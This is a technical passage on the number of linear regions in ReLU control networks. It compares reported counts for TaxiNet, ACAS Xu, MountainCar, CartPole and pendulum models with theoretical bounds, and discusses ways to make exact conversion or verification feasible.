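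The theorem for one hidden layer makes it possible to list, and so count, all the regions in polynomial time when n₀ is fixed. This also holds for deeper networks if L is fixed too, because the worst-case number of regions is then polynomial in n and a layer-by-layer converter does polynomial work per region. As with the bound on tree size, though, the degree n₀·L can be so high that conversion is impossible in practice.

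Fixing n₀ alone does not guarantee polynomial-time conversion. The sawtooth network has one input but 3^L linear pieces, so converting it takes time exponential in its depth. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* also covers two-level lattice networks, which take minimums and then maximums of K affine functions. Their control laws can change only where two of these functions are equal, which gives K(K − 1)/2 hyperplanes and a number of regions that grows at most as K^(2n₀). Every ReLU controller has an equivalent two-level lattice network, but for some deep networks K is exponential in the number of neurons, so rewriting a controller in this form does not necessarily help.

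To predict whether a particular conversion will finish, an engineer therefore mainly needs to estimate the number of regions in the formula. The engineer can measure the time per region on the first few hundred regions, and it should not change much afterwards, because every region starts with the same number of inequalities. Vincent and Schwager write that no method has been shown to estimate the number of regions accurately without listing them. Apart from the exact formula for a single layer in general position, an engineer has only the worst-case bound and the typical estimate R(N, n₀), and a trained controller's region count may differ from that estimate by a large factor.

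A marching algorithm also gives a lower bound on the number of regions as it runs, because each pattern it has processed or put on the waiting list belongs to a different region. In the hand-worked network, it has found four of the seven regions after processing the first. The number of regions remaining is unknown while the waiting list is still growing, but the user can abandon the conversion once the regions already found need more time or storage than is available.

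## Region counts reported for control networks

Only a finished conversion gives the true number of regions in a trained control network, and few papers report one. The networks in the table compute different things. The MountainCar, CartPole and ACAS Xu networks are controllers. The van der Pol and pendulum networks are plant models, which predict the system's next state. TaxiNet is a closed-loop map, which combines a controller with models of the aircraft and its camera. Where a row covers several networks, semicolons separate one network's hidden layers from the next's.

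| Task | Network | n₀ | Hidden layers | Domain | Count | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | Plant model, one step | 2 | 20, 20 | not given | 248 regions | not given | Vincent and Schwager |
| Pendulum with motor | Plant model | 3 | not given | ±180°, ±180°/s, ±5 N·m | 217 regions | not given | Vincent and Schwager |
| TaxiNet | Closed loop | 2 | not given | ±5 m, ±15° | 93,298 regions | 44 hours | Vincent and Schwager |
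| MountainCar | Controller | 2 | 1 | whole space | 3 leaves | under 60 s | Chang and colleagues |
| MountainCar | Controllers | 2 | 64; 32, 32; 64, 64 | whole space | in a chart only | under 60 s each | Chang and colleagues |
| CartPole | Controllers | 4 | 8; 8, 8 | whole space | in a chart only | under 60 s each | Chang and colleagues |
| ACAS Xu | Controllers | 5 | 300 neurons in total | inputs of one safety property | no full count | 0.01 to 32 s | Vincent and Schwager |

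### Plant models with a few hundred regions

The van der Pol oscillator is a two-variable system that often serves as a test case for stability methods. Vincent and Schwager used its reverse-time form,

ẋ₁ = −x₂, ẋ₂ = x₁ + x₂(x₁² − 1),

in which states inside a certain closed curve settle at the origin and states outside it do not. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict the state a tenth of a second ahead, and marching found 248 regions.

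That is a small number for 40 neurons. One likely reason is that the state changes little in a tenth of a second, so the next state is the present one plus a small correction. Neurons that stay on throughout the operating range can carry the state through the network without adding a boundary.

The pendulum has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, but the network that models it has three inputs because it must predict the next state for any motor torque. The network has 217 regions over the whole range of angles, speeds up to 180 degrees per second and torques up to 5 newton-metres. A single layer of 11 neurons in general position would have more, since R(11, 3) is 232. The network may have been very small, or many of its boundaries may lie outside the domain. Modelling the pendulum also takes few bends, because the angular acceleration is linear in the torque and nonlinear only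 in the angle.

Although this model has only 217 regions, the analysis after conversion took ten hours. Vincent and Schwager passed the regions to MPT3, a MATLAB toolbox for piecewise-affine systems, to find a control invariant set, which is a set of states within which some allowed torque can always keep the pendulum. The toolbox starts with the whole domain and repeatedly discards states from which no allowed torque leads back into the remaining set. It finished after 61 rounds, and the resulting set consists of 958 polyhedra.

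The pendulum weighs one kilogram and is one metre long, so gravity exerts a torque of up to 9.81 newton-metres, almost twice what the motor can supply. The set has three separate parts. One surrounds the upright position, where the motor can still hold the pendulum up. The other two lie on either side of the hanging position, which the model does not allow the pendulum to pass through. A single convex set could not represent these three parts, and the exact list of regions made it possible to find them all.

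### How TaxiNet became a two-input network

TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to steer a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Its controller takes a downsampled image, so the input dimension is the number of pixels in that image. Converting the controller directly would mean dividing up the space of all possible images, although the camera could produce only a tiny fraction of them.

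Vincent and Schwager converted the closed loop instead. Its state has two variables, the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. Three networks turn the present state into the next one:

1. An observation network predicts the downsampled image that the camera would record at (p, θ). Vincent and Schwager adapted it from earlier work that used images from a flight simulator.
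2. The control network maps this image to a rudder angle u.
3. A dynamics network takes p, θ and u and predicts the state a fifth of a second later. It approximates simple steering equations for an aircraft moving at five metres per second.

Written as one function, with x for the state, this is

x_next = f_dyn(x, f_ctrl(f_obs(x))).

The whole function is also a ReLU network. The output layer of the observation network is affine, so it merges with the first weighted sum of the control network, and the image does not have to be an input. The dynamics network also needs the original state, which the combined network can carry past the other two components. For example, p is at least −5 in the chosen domain, so a neuron that computes max(0, p + 5) always outputs p + 5, and subtracting 5 later recovers p without creating a region boundary.

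As (p, θ) varies, the predicted images form a surface of at most two dimensions in the space of all images. The conversion covers only the parts of the controller's piecewise-affine function that this surface meets, as with the redundant third sensor earlier.

The conversion is exact for the three networks together, but not necessarily for the aircraft. If the observation network predicts an image that differs from what the camera records, the controller may output a different rudder angle than it would for the real image, and the converted map will then give the wrong next state. The count of 93,298 regions also reflects boundaries from the observation and dynamics networks, so it does not measure the controller alone.

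Marching covered distances up to five metres and heading errors up to 15 degrees. It took 44 hours on a desktop computer with two Intel Xeon processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. In an even grid with the same number of cells, each cell would measure about three centimetres by a tenth of a degree. Some polyhedra in the later stability analysis were so small that Vincent and Schwager had to plot them as points.

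That analysis found two stable equilibria and one unstable one. Vincent and Schwager then computed which states reach the neighbourhood of each stable equilibrium within 51 steps. These regions of attraction consist of 13,805 polyhedra. According to their paper, earlier methods for finding regions of attraction had been tried only on systems with around a thousand regions. One alternative, which searches for a Lyapunov function by linear programming, would have needed about 400,000 variables for TaxiNet. A list of 100,000 regions can therefore be too long for the methods meant to use it, even when a computer can produce it in two days.

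### Decision trees for MountainCar and CartPole

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The controller takes the car's position and velocity as input and accelerates left, accelerates right or does nothing. In CartPole, the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, based on the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

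Chang and colleagues trained each controller for ten million steps and converted each one in under 60 seconds. Their trees cover the whole input space, including positions and speeds that the system can never reach. The trees have fewer leaves than a naive tree that splits at every node for every neuron, and the percentage saved grows with the number of layers. They show the leaf counts in a chart and state only one in the text, which is three leaves for a MountainCar controller with a single hidden neuron.

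The conversion times still give some indication of tree size. The largest MountainCar network that Chang and colleagues show has two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the bound in their proof allows its tree up to 17.3 million leaves. Each split requires a linear program, so a tree that large would need at least 17.3 million of them. At the 10,000 programs per second assumed in the estimates above, a solver would finish only 600,000 in 60 seconds. Unless their solver was much faster than that, the tree was far smaller than the worst case.

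Chang and colleagues observe that trees grew faster for CartPole than for MountainCar and attribute this to the number of state variables. The single-layer estimate supports their explanation. Adding a second layer of eight neurons raises the estimated number of regions for CartPole from 163 to 2,517, a factor of 15. Adding a second layer of 64 neurons raises it for MountainCar from 2,081 to 8,257, a factor of four. In both tasks, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the estimate by roughly 2^n₀, where n₀ is the number of state variables.

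The comparison also shows that the CartPole result depends heavily on narrow layers. With the two layers of 64 neurons used for MountainCar, a CartPole controller would have an estimated 11 million regions, and converting it in 60 seconds would require processing more than 180,000 regions per second. The experiments therefore establish that exact conversion works with four inputs and layers of eight neurons, but not that it works with four inputs in general.

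A small tree does not guarantee easy verification either. Chang and colleagues first tried to check an entire trajectory at once by giving a solver one copy of the controller per time step and having it search for a failure. For MountainCar, they compared a network with one hidden neuron to its three-leaf tree. The solver took more than 60,000 seconds, almost 17 hours, on trajectories longer than 38 steps with the network and 64 steps with the tree. Over 64 steps, three leaves allow 3⁶⁴ conceivable sequences, about 3 × 10³⁰. For CartPole, the solver could not get beyond ten steps within the time limit for any network or tree.

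They then moved forward one or two steps at a time and replaced the set of reachable states with a rectangle that contains it. This can overestimate which states the system can reach, and the error accumulates, but each problem stays small. The verification speed-ups mentioned at the start come from using this method for 200 steps on MountainCar and 25 on CartPole.

### Five inputs on part of the input space

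ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs that describe distance, angles and speeds relative to another aircraft. Each network selects one of five advisories, including "Clear of Conflict".

Vincent and Schwager tested four of these networks against a requirement called Property 3. A network violates it if it ever reports "Clear of Conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The algorithm marches through the regions that contain such situations and looks in each one for inputs that lead to the forbidden advisory. Vincent and Schwager compared it with three other exact verifiers, all running on a single processor core:

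| Network | Result | Marching | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁,₇ | unsafe | 0.01 s | 6.66 s | 2.15 s | 0.70 s |
| N₁,₈ | unsafe | 0.01 s | 5.45 s | 4.32 s | 1.49 s |
| N₃,₈ | safe | 19.72 s | 9.35 s | 231.28 s | 40.13 s |
| N₅,₆ | safe | 31.92 s | 17.28 s | 366.39 s | 54.07 s |

Marching was fastest on the two unsafe networks because it can stop at the first region with a violation. The face-lattice method processes the network layer by layer and gives no result until it finishes, but it was about twice as fast on the safe networks, where marching also had to cover the whole input set.

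These times are for Property 3, which covers only a small part of the input space, so they don't show that a complete ACAS Xu network could be converted in half a minute. The number of regions falls steeply as the domain shrinks. If boundaries are spread evenly, reducing each of the five input ranges to a tenth leaves about one in 100,000 of the regions.

By a rough calculation, the runs probably covered few regions. On the same laptop, Vincent and Schwager's algorithm processed a two-input network with 400 neurons at about 35 regions per second, a speed at which it would cover about 1,100 regions in 32 seconds. For 300 neurons and five inputs, the typical estimate N^n₀/n₀! is about 20 billion regions.

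### The counts beside the bounds

The next table compares the available counts with the typical estimate N^n₀/n₀! and the product bound R(n, n₀)^L, or the corresponding product for unequal layers. It also includes the damped-pendulum model of Robinson and colleagues and a randomly initialised network that Vincent and Schwager use as an illustration, because both help to interpret the van der Pol result. The table omits TaxiNet and the pendulum with a motor because the estimate and the bound both require the layer sizes.

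| Network | n₀ | Hidden layers | Reported regions | N^n₀/n₀! | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 2 | 10, 10 | 166 | 200 | 3,136 |
| Damped pendulum | 2 | 15, 5 | 116 | 200 | 1,936 |
| Van der Pol, one step | 2 | 20, 20 | 248 | 800 | 44,521 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 64 | not stated | 2,048 | 2,081 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 32, 32 | not stated | 2,048 | 279,841 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 64, 64 | not stated | 8,192 | 4,330,561 |
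| CartPole | 4 | 8 | not stated | 171 | 163 |
| CartPole | 4 | 8, 8 | not stated | 2,731 | 26,569 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 neurons | no full count | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10³⁸ for six layers of 50 |

For CartPole with one layer of eight neurons, the estimate exceeds the bound because N^n₀/n₀! is accurate only when there are many more neurons than inputs. The bounds for MountainCar and CartPole limit the number of regions, and the trees can have more leaves than regions because of the argmax.

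Where a count exists, the typical estimate is much closer to it than the worst-case bound is. The van der Pol model has 31% of the estimated number of regions but about 0.6% of the number that the product bound allows. The damped-pendulum model has 58% of the estimate, and the random network has 83%. All three counts are below the estimate, as with the trained classifiers described earlier.

Vincent and Schwager suggest N^n₀ as a better approximation than 2^N. For the van der Pol model, this gives 1,600 regions, more than six times the actual count. Their approximation does not divide by n₀!, an omission that would matter much more with six inputs, where n₀! is 720.

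Three networks with two inputs are too few to test the estimate well. The van der Pol count corresponds to boundaries about 56% as dense in each direction as the estimate assumes. If the same ratio held for a six-input network, it would have 0.56⁶, or about 3%, of the estimated number of regions. Two-input counts can therefore confirm that ordinary training produces far fewer regions than the worst case, but they are not enough to predict a six-input count to within a factor of ten.

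### From 44 hours to several years

TaxiNet took 44 hours, or 1.7 seconds per region. At that rate, the same desktop would need about 4.5 years for the 83 million regions of a single layer of 64 neurons with six inputs.

This is probably too high for such a small network. The work per region grows with the square of the number of neurons, and a network that predicts an image and then interprets it presumably has many more than 64. Neurons that never switch within the domain also slow the conversion, because each one adds an inequality to test without adding a region. At the laptop's speed of 35 regions per second, the 83 million regions would take 27 days. Both computers are now old, and Vincent and Schwager used GLPK, an open-source solver for linear programs.

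The figure of 83 million is an uncertain estimate for any particular controller. It counts regions across the whole input space, so a restricted operating range would lower it. But one layer of 64 neurons is a modest network for six inputs. Two layers of 64 have an estimated 5.7 billion regions, which would take five years even at the laptop's speed.

A single layer of 432 neurons in general position has 93,529 regions with two inputs, almost exactly TaxiNet's number. If the closed loop had a third state variable, such as the aircraft's speed, and the boundaries depended on it as strongly as on the other two, the same 432 neurons would create 13.4 million regions. If the time per region stayed roughly the same, the conversion would take almost nine months. With a fourth such variable, there would be 1.4 billion regions and the conversion would take 78 years.

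A faster computer or solver could reduce these times by a large factor, but at this size each additional state variable multiplies them by about 100. Going from two state variables to three would therefore stop most engineers from converting a closed loop as complex as TaxiNet's, well before they reached six.

### Missing counts above four inputs

The table of published cases has no full count for a control network with five or more inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, but the runs cover only the situations in Property 3. The only complete conversions with four inputs are the CartPole trees, whose networks have layers of eight neurons. The only three-input case is a plant model, not a controller. Wang's counts with seven inputs came from random networks and spiral classifiers with ten neurons, and the HalfCheetah counts of Cohan and colleagues include only regions along paths through the input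 space. Other authors may have counted larger control networks, but these results give very little support for the upper half of the range from two to six state variables.

Research on model predictive control can use regions without listing those of a trained network. The exact control law of a linear problem is already piecewise-affine, and *AReN* (2019) derives an upper bound on the law's number of affine regions. It then uses this bound to choose a ReLU architecture large enough to represent the law. A trained network of that size can have many more regions than the law it represents.

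*In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC* (2020) also discusses architecture in terms of the number of regions, using upper and lower bounds on the maximum. These bounds do not determine how many regions a trained network has.

*Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis* (2020) takes a ReLU network that approximates a predictive controller and derives the polyhedron and affine law for each activation pattern, as an exact converter would. It also describes the network as an affine function with an additional binary variable for the state of each neuron. An optimiser can search over these variables for an extreme output and rule out many patterns at once, so the regions don't have to be listed or counted, although their number may affect how hard the search is.

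The input dimension of an image-based task can be easy to underestimate. CarRacing, for example, simulates driving a car on a flat track, and a few numbers would describe the car's motion. But the standard version supplies images of 96 × 96 pixels (*Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2020), so a controller that takes one image has 9,216 inputs even in greyscale.

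With that many inputs, the first layer almost certainly has fewer neurons than inputs, so in general position all 2ⁿ activation patterns of its n neurons occur. A first layer of only 20 neurons creates more than a million regions, and one of 64 creates about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The same paper trained ordinary decision trees to imitate an image-based controller. On each individual track, trees with 16 or more levels of tests matched the controller's actions almost perfectly on validation data. A tree with 16 levels has at most 65,536 leaves, but it is an approximation and may give a different action for images outside the data. A small tree for CarRacing is therefore evidence about exact conversion only if it reproduces the network for every input. The relevant n₀ is the number of inputs to the converted network, which may be far smaller if another component first reduces the image to a few features.

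Full conversion may be possible at five and six inputs, although the table has no full counts for them. A six-input controller with CartPole's two layers of eight neurons can have at most 39,203 regions, fewer than half as many as Vincent and Schwager found for TaxiNet. The typical estimate, R(16, 6), is 14,893. At 1.7 seconds per region, the worst case would take less than 19 hours. An engineer could therefore extend the table to six inputs with existing methods, provided a network this small can perform the control task.

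## When fewer dimensions or fewer regions are enough

As with TaxiNet, an engineer can often reduce the input dimension by converting the whole closed loop instead of the controller alone. Suppose a controller reads 20 range-finder distances and steers a robot between fixed walls. The robot's position and heading, three numbers in all, determine every reading, so composing the controller with models of the sensor and the plant gives a closed-loop map with three inputs instead of 20.

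### The dimension of the closed loop

A composed network contains the neurons of all its components, but its input dimension is that of the plant state. If the robot's controller has one layer of 64 neurons, it can have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ regions over all conceivable sensor readings. Adding 64 neurons for the sensor model and 32 for the plant model gives a closed loop with 160 neurons but only three state variables, for which the single-layer estimate R(160, 3) is 682,801 regions.

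The state must include everything that varies and affects the action. If a controller also receives the previous reading, that reading is part of the state, and a movable obstacle adds its coordinates. Composition does not help with HalfCheetah, because its 17 observations already describe the robot's positions and velocities.

The converted loop is again exact only for the learned sensor and plant models. Adding a disturbance w to the output can represent an error in the plant model's predicted next state. No neuron receives w, so it creates no new boundaries, but a safety analysis must hold for every allowed w. An error in the sensor model's predicted observation, however, can switch the controller's neurons on or off. Covering all such errors exactly would require an extra input for each reading that might be wrong, which would bring back the dimensions that composition removed.

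### Unrolling several steps

A closed-loop map predicts one time step. Vincent and Schwager point out that T steps are equivalent to a single ReLU network made of T copies of the original joined end to end. This network has TN hidden neurons in TL hidden layers and the same input dimension, n₀. Since the typical region count grows as N^n₀/n₀!, unrolling T steps should multiply it by about T^n₀.

The van der Pol model roughly follows this rule. The one-step network has 248 regions and the ten-step network has 33,946, which is 137 times as many, compared with the predicted factor of 10² = 100 for two state variables. If every step could cut each existing region into 248 pieces, the ten-step network would have about 10²⁴ regions. With six state variables, the rule predicts that ten steps would multiply the count by a million.

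For TaxiNet, Vincent and Schwager avoided unrolling by applying the one-step map backwards 51 times and merging polyhedra after each step. Joining 51 copies of the map would have produced about 243 million regions by the T^n₀ rule. The stepwise method gives the same set of starting states but does not produce an affine law that takes a state directly to its position 51 steps later.

### When a preimage stays in one piece

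Vincent and Schwager find part of a region of attraction by taking a small set around the equilibrium and computing its preimage, the states that enter the set after a given number of steps. A preimage can have several separate pieces, so the algorithm would normally have to search the whole domain.

The search can be much shorter if the map is a homeomorphism, a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse. The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so the algorithm can start inside the preimage and cross only the region faces that intersect it. For the ten-step van der Pol model, this reduced the number of regions explored from 33,946 to 2,735 and the time from 16 minutes to one. The computed preimage is still exact, but the algorithm does not list the regions outside the search.

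The earlier sawtooth is not a homeomorphism, because values of s between 0.4 and 0.6 come from three separate intervals of x. A search that starts in one of these intervals would miss the other two.

Vincent and Schwager use determinants to test whether the map is a homeomorphism. For each region's matrix C and each r from 1 to n₀, they compute the determinant of the top-left r × r block. The map is a homeomorphism if, for every r, this determinant is nonzero and has the same sign in all regions. With one input, the only determinant is the slope, so the sawtooth fails the test because its slopes alternate in sign.

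A composition of homeomorphisms is a homeomorphism, so testing the 248 one-step regions was enough to justify the ten-step shortcut. But the test needs the complete list of one-step regions, so it reduces the computation for unrolling but not for the first conversion.

For some networks, it is feasible to check the one-to-one property without that list. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a known method for networks with one hidden layer takes time (n₀ + 1)^n₀ multiplied by a polynomial in the number of neurons, whose degree does not depend on n₀. For six inputs (n₀ = 6), the first factor is 117,649. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, no method with this kind of running time exists for networks with two or more hidden layers.

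Vincent and Schwager were surprised by how many of their learned systems passed the determinant test, including TaxiNet's closed loop, even though nothing in the training encouraged it. The short time step may explain this, because it keeps every C close to the identity matrix, whose blocks all have determinant one. The short time step may also explain the low van der Pol count. The shortcut applies to closed-loop maps and plant models but not to most controllers, because they return fewer actions than they take state variables.

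### Converting only the operating range

A converter can also restrict the domain to the operating range. The conversion is then exact for every input in that range but gives no information about inputs outside it, so a safety argument must also show that the system stays within the range.

Yarbrough and colleagues listed all the regions of several networks within bounded domains, including networks with more inputs than those tabulated earlier. The table compares these region counts with the single-layer estimate for the whole input space. LunarLander is a simulated landing task, and Rejoin is an aerospace control benchmark.

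| Network | n₀ | Hidden layers | Regions in the domain | R(N, n₀), whole space | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 2 | 256 × 4, 16 × 2, 8 | 280,217 | 566,581 | 78 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 50 × 6 | 39,835 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 8 s |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 × 2 | 734 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 5 s |
| Rejoin | 8 | 256 × 2 | 6,370,164 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 16 min |

The TaxiNet count differs from the 93,298 regions of Vincent and Schwager, so either the network or the domain must be different.

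The count is about half the estimate with two inputs, but billions of times smaller than the estimate with eight. A moderate restriction on each variable can explain this, as in the earlier ACAS Xu runs. If boundaries were spread evenly, the last three counts would correspond to domains covering between 1/19 and 1/14 of the relevant range in each direction. Training may explain part of the difference, because the estimate is for typical random networks.

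A complete list of regions is therefore still possible with eight inputs if the domain is small enough. Input dimension alone does not reliably predict the number of regions. The LunarLander and Rejoin networks both have eight inputs and two hidden layers, but one has almost 9,000 times as many regions as the other.

The Rejoin run processed about 6,800 regions per second on a 64-core processor, compared with 35 per second on Vincent and Schwager's laptop. At that rate, the estimated 5.7 billion regions of a six-input network with two layers of 64 neurons would take about ten days instead of the five years estimated earlier. Adding two state variables would more than cancel this speed-up of almost 200 times, because it would multiply the estimated number of regions by 268.

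### Following the system from its starting states

If the engineer knows which states the system can start in, a converter can list only the regions that the system's trajectories visit. It finds the regions that overlap the set of starting states, applies their affine laws to get the set of next states, and repeats the process from that set.

Suppose the hand-worked controller with seven regions drives a plant that adds half the action u to each state variable at every step, and both variables start between 0.1 and 0.4. Every starting state then lies in region 110, where u = −x₁ − x₂. After one step x₁ = −x₂, so the state is in region 100 or 010, or at the origin on the edge of both. In region 100 the law u = −x₁ halves x₁ and lowers x₂, which keeps the state in that region. The same holds for 010 with the variables exchanged. Three of the seven regions are therefore enough to describe the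 system's behaviour from these starting states for all time.

The guarantee covers every trajectory from the starting set, but an unexpected disturbance can move the state outside the part of the state space that the converter has examined. The guarantee holds for all future time only if the set of visited states stops growing, as it does here; otherwise it holds only up to the last computed step. The sets can also fragment, because a set that meets four regions produces up to four new polyhedra, each of which can split again at the next step. Vincent and Schwager describe this forward computation, but the saving they measured on the van der Pol model is for the backward version.

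### Stopping early, following a surface and taking slices

A search for a violation can stop at the first region that contains one, as in the ACAS Xu runs, although any other violations then remain unknown. Stopping early can save a lot of time even when violations are rare. Yarbrough and colleagues tested a candidate Lyapunov function for a two-joint robot arm with four state variables. Their program found the only violating region after 13 seconds, while checking every region took 125 seconds.

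Some safety proofs need only the regions along a surface. A barrier certificate is a function h that is positive at the starting states and negative at the unsafe ones, so a trajectory cannot become unsafe without crossing the surface h = 0. If a ReLU network computes h, then h = w · x + b within each region. For dynamics ẋ = f(x), *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* proves that it is necessary and sufficient to check w · f(x) ≥ 0 on the part of the surface in each region, which means that the motion never points towards negative h. The paper's algorithm finds one region that the surface crosses and follows the surface from neighbour to neighbour. A single connected piece of the safe set is enough if it contains the starting states.

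A flat surface gives a rough estimate of the saving. It has one dimension fewer than the input space, so it meets at most R(N, n₀ − 1) of a single layer's regions. With 96 neurons and six inputs, that is about 65 million regions instead of 992 million. A bent surface can meet more, but the exponent of N should still fall by about one. The proof establishes complete safety for the starting set, but not that the system settles at an equilibrium.

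Taking a slice of the state space removes more dimensions. In the input space of a 64-neuron layer, a line meets at most 65 regions and a plane at most 2,081, however many inputs the layer has. The list of regions is exact on the slice but doesn't cover nearby states outside it, and the system usually leaves the slice after one step. Slices are useful for plots and for finding violations, but they are rarely enough to prove that a controller is safe.

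An analysis that fixes some inputs can support a proof if those inputs stay constant in operation. Suppose two aircraft keep their speeds throughout an encounter. Fixing both speeds leaves an ACAS Xu network with three inputs, and the estimated number of regions falls from 20 billion to about 4.5 million. The result holds only for that pair of speeds, and checking a grid of pairs would not cover the speeds between them.

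### Regions near a given input

An engineer may need to know only how a controller behaves near one operating point. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) gives an upper bound on the number of regions that meet a ball of radius r around a chosen input. Its algorithm calculates, layer by layer, how far each neuron's weighted sum could change within the ball. If the possible change is smaller than the sum's distance from zero at the centre, the neuron cannot switch on or off. If C neurons might switch, at most 2^C regions meet the ball.

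In the hand-worked network, the point (0.2, 0.3) lies at distances of 0.2, 0.3 and about 0.35 from the three boundaries. Within a radius of 0.25, only the first neuron can switch, so the bound is two regions, which is exact. Within a radius of 0.4, all three neurons can switch and the bound rises to eight, although the ball meets only five regions.

For larger C, the input dimension gives a better bound. If the C neurons are all in one layer, at most R(C, n₀) regions meet the ball. With 20 such neurons and six inputs, this bound is 60,460, compared with 2²⁰ (about a million). For several layers, the bound is the product of R(Cₗ, n₀) over the layers, where Cₗ is the number of neurons in layer l that might switch. If the 20 neurons are divided equally between two layers, the bound is 848² = 719,104.

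The most useful result is C = 0, because the controller then follows a single affine law throughout the ball. An engineer can compute this law from one activation pattern and, if the plant is also linear, apply ordinary linear control theory without any conversion. This analysis is valid only while the state stays in the ball.

Zhu and colleagues tested their bound on image classifiers, not controllers. They trained networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from fours in 6 × 6 pixel images and used neighbourhoods of radius 0.4. The number of training images with only one region in their neighbourhood almost always rose during training until the networks converged. Even so, the neighbourhoods of training images tended to contain more regions than those of arbitrary points. Both findings are based on upper bounds, which may not track the true counts perfectly.

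### Splitting only where a property requires it

It may be possible to answer a yes-or-no question about a controller without listing its regions. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the hand-worked controller never returns a positive action when both inputs are between −1 and 0.8. This square contains five regions, and u = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃. Simple bounds on the three neurons give only u ≤ 0.6, so a verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If the third neuron is off, then h₃ = 0 and u cannot be positive. If it is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so both inputs are at least 0.2, the first two neurons are also on, and the action is exactly −1. These two cases complete the proof, and the first covers four of the five regions. The weaker claim u ≤ 0.7 needs no split because the simple bounds already prove it.

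This method is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranks α,β-CROWN first of 13 tools. α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it propagates through the network on a graphics processor. The competition's benchmarks include image classifiers with thousands of inputs, which have too many regions to list completely. A typical task is to show that small changes to one image don't change its classification.

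These examples support the argument that a controller can be too large to convert but still small enough to verify exactly. The number of cases a verifier must check depends on the property and how tight the bounds are, so the verifier can treat billions of regions together if none of them comes close to violating the property.

In the worst case, however, branch and bound cannot avoid the effect of the input dimension. Froese and colleagues study the simple question of whether a network with one output ever returns a positive value. Listing all the regions answers it in roughly n^(L·n₀) steps for L hidden layers of width n and input dimension n₀. They prove that this is essentially optimal for general ReLU networks if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Their proof converts a graph problem, finding k nodes that are all connected to each other, into a network whose input dimension is proportional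 to k. A verifier that was fast for every such network would therefore solve the graph problem faster than researchers believe possible. The theorem does not show that ordinary controllers are this difficult.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared the two approaches on stability proofs. In each test, the Lyapunov function was a ReLU network, and the verifier had to show that this function decreases along the system's true nonlinear dynamics. The robot arm's neural controller uses tanh activations instead of ReLU, and the other systems have no controller. In the epidemic model, each state variable is the infection level at one node of a network. The time limit was one hour, and times are in seconds.

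| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | List regions, then check each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 | over 1 hour | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Here the listing method succeeds with more than six state variables, where the general verifiers fail. But the Lyapunov networks for seven to ten variables had three layers of only eight neurons each and between 107 and 184 regions. Listing the regions took little time, and each check was easier because V has a constant gradient within a region. For a network with billions of regions, the general verifiers could easily do better. The results show that listing can be better for verifying a small network, even one with ten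 inputs, but they do not measure how well either method verifies a wide ReLU controller.

Both approaches also depend on numerical tolerances. The program of Yarbrough and colleagues skips regions whose largest inscribed ball is below a small threshold. Ladner and colleagues note that whether a counterexample very close to the limit is valid can depend on the details of floating-point arithmetic. In the competition, a counterexample that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool that claimed a proof.

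### Tasks that still need the whole list

Uses of the conversion other than verification may need every region. Replacing the network with an equivalent decision tree requires every leaf that the controller might use. The determinant test for a homeomorphism uses the matrix of every region in the domain. Vincent and Schwager find equilibria by solving (I − C)x = d in each region and keeping the solutions that lie inside it, so they could miss an equilibrium if they skipped a region.

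A complete list can also give a more useful answer to a yes-or-no question. For an early candidate Lyapunov function on the Lorenz system, all three programs in the comparison found a first violation in about two seconds. The two general verifiers then stopped, but the listing method continued and had found 221 violations after 12 seconds, which gave the training procedure counterexamples from every region where the candidate failed.
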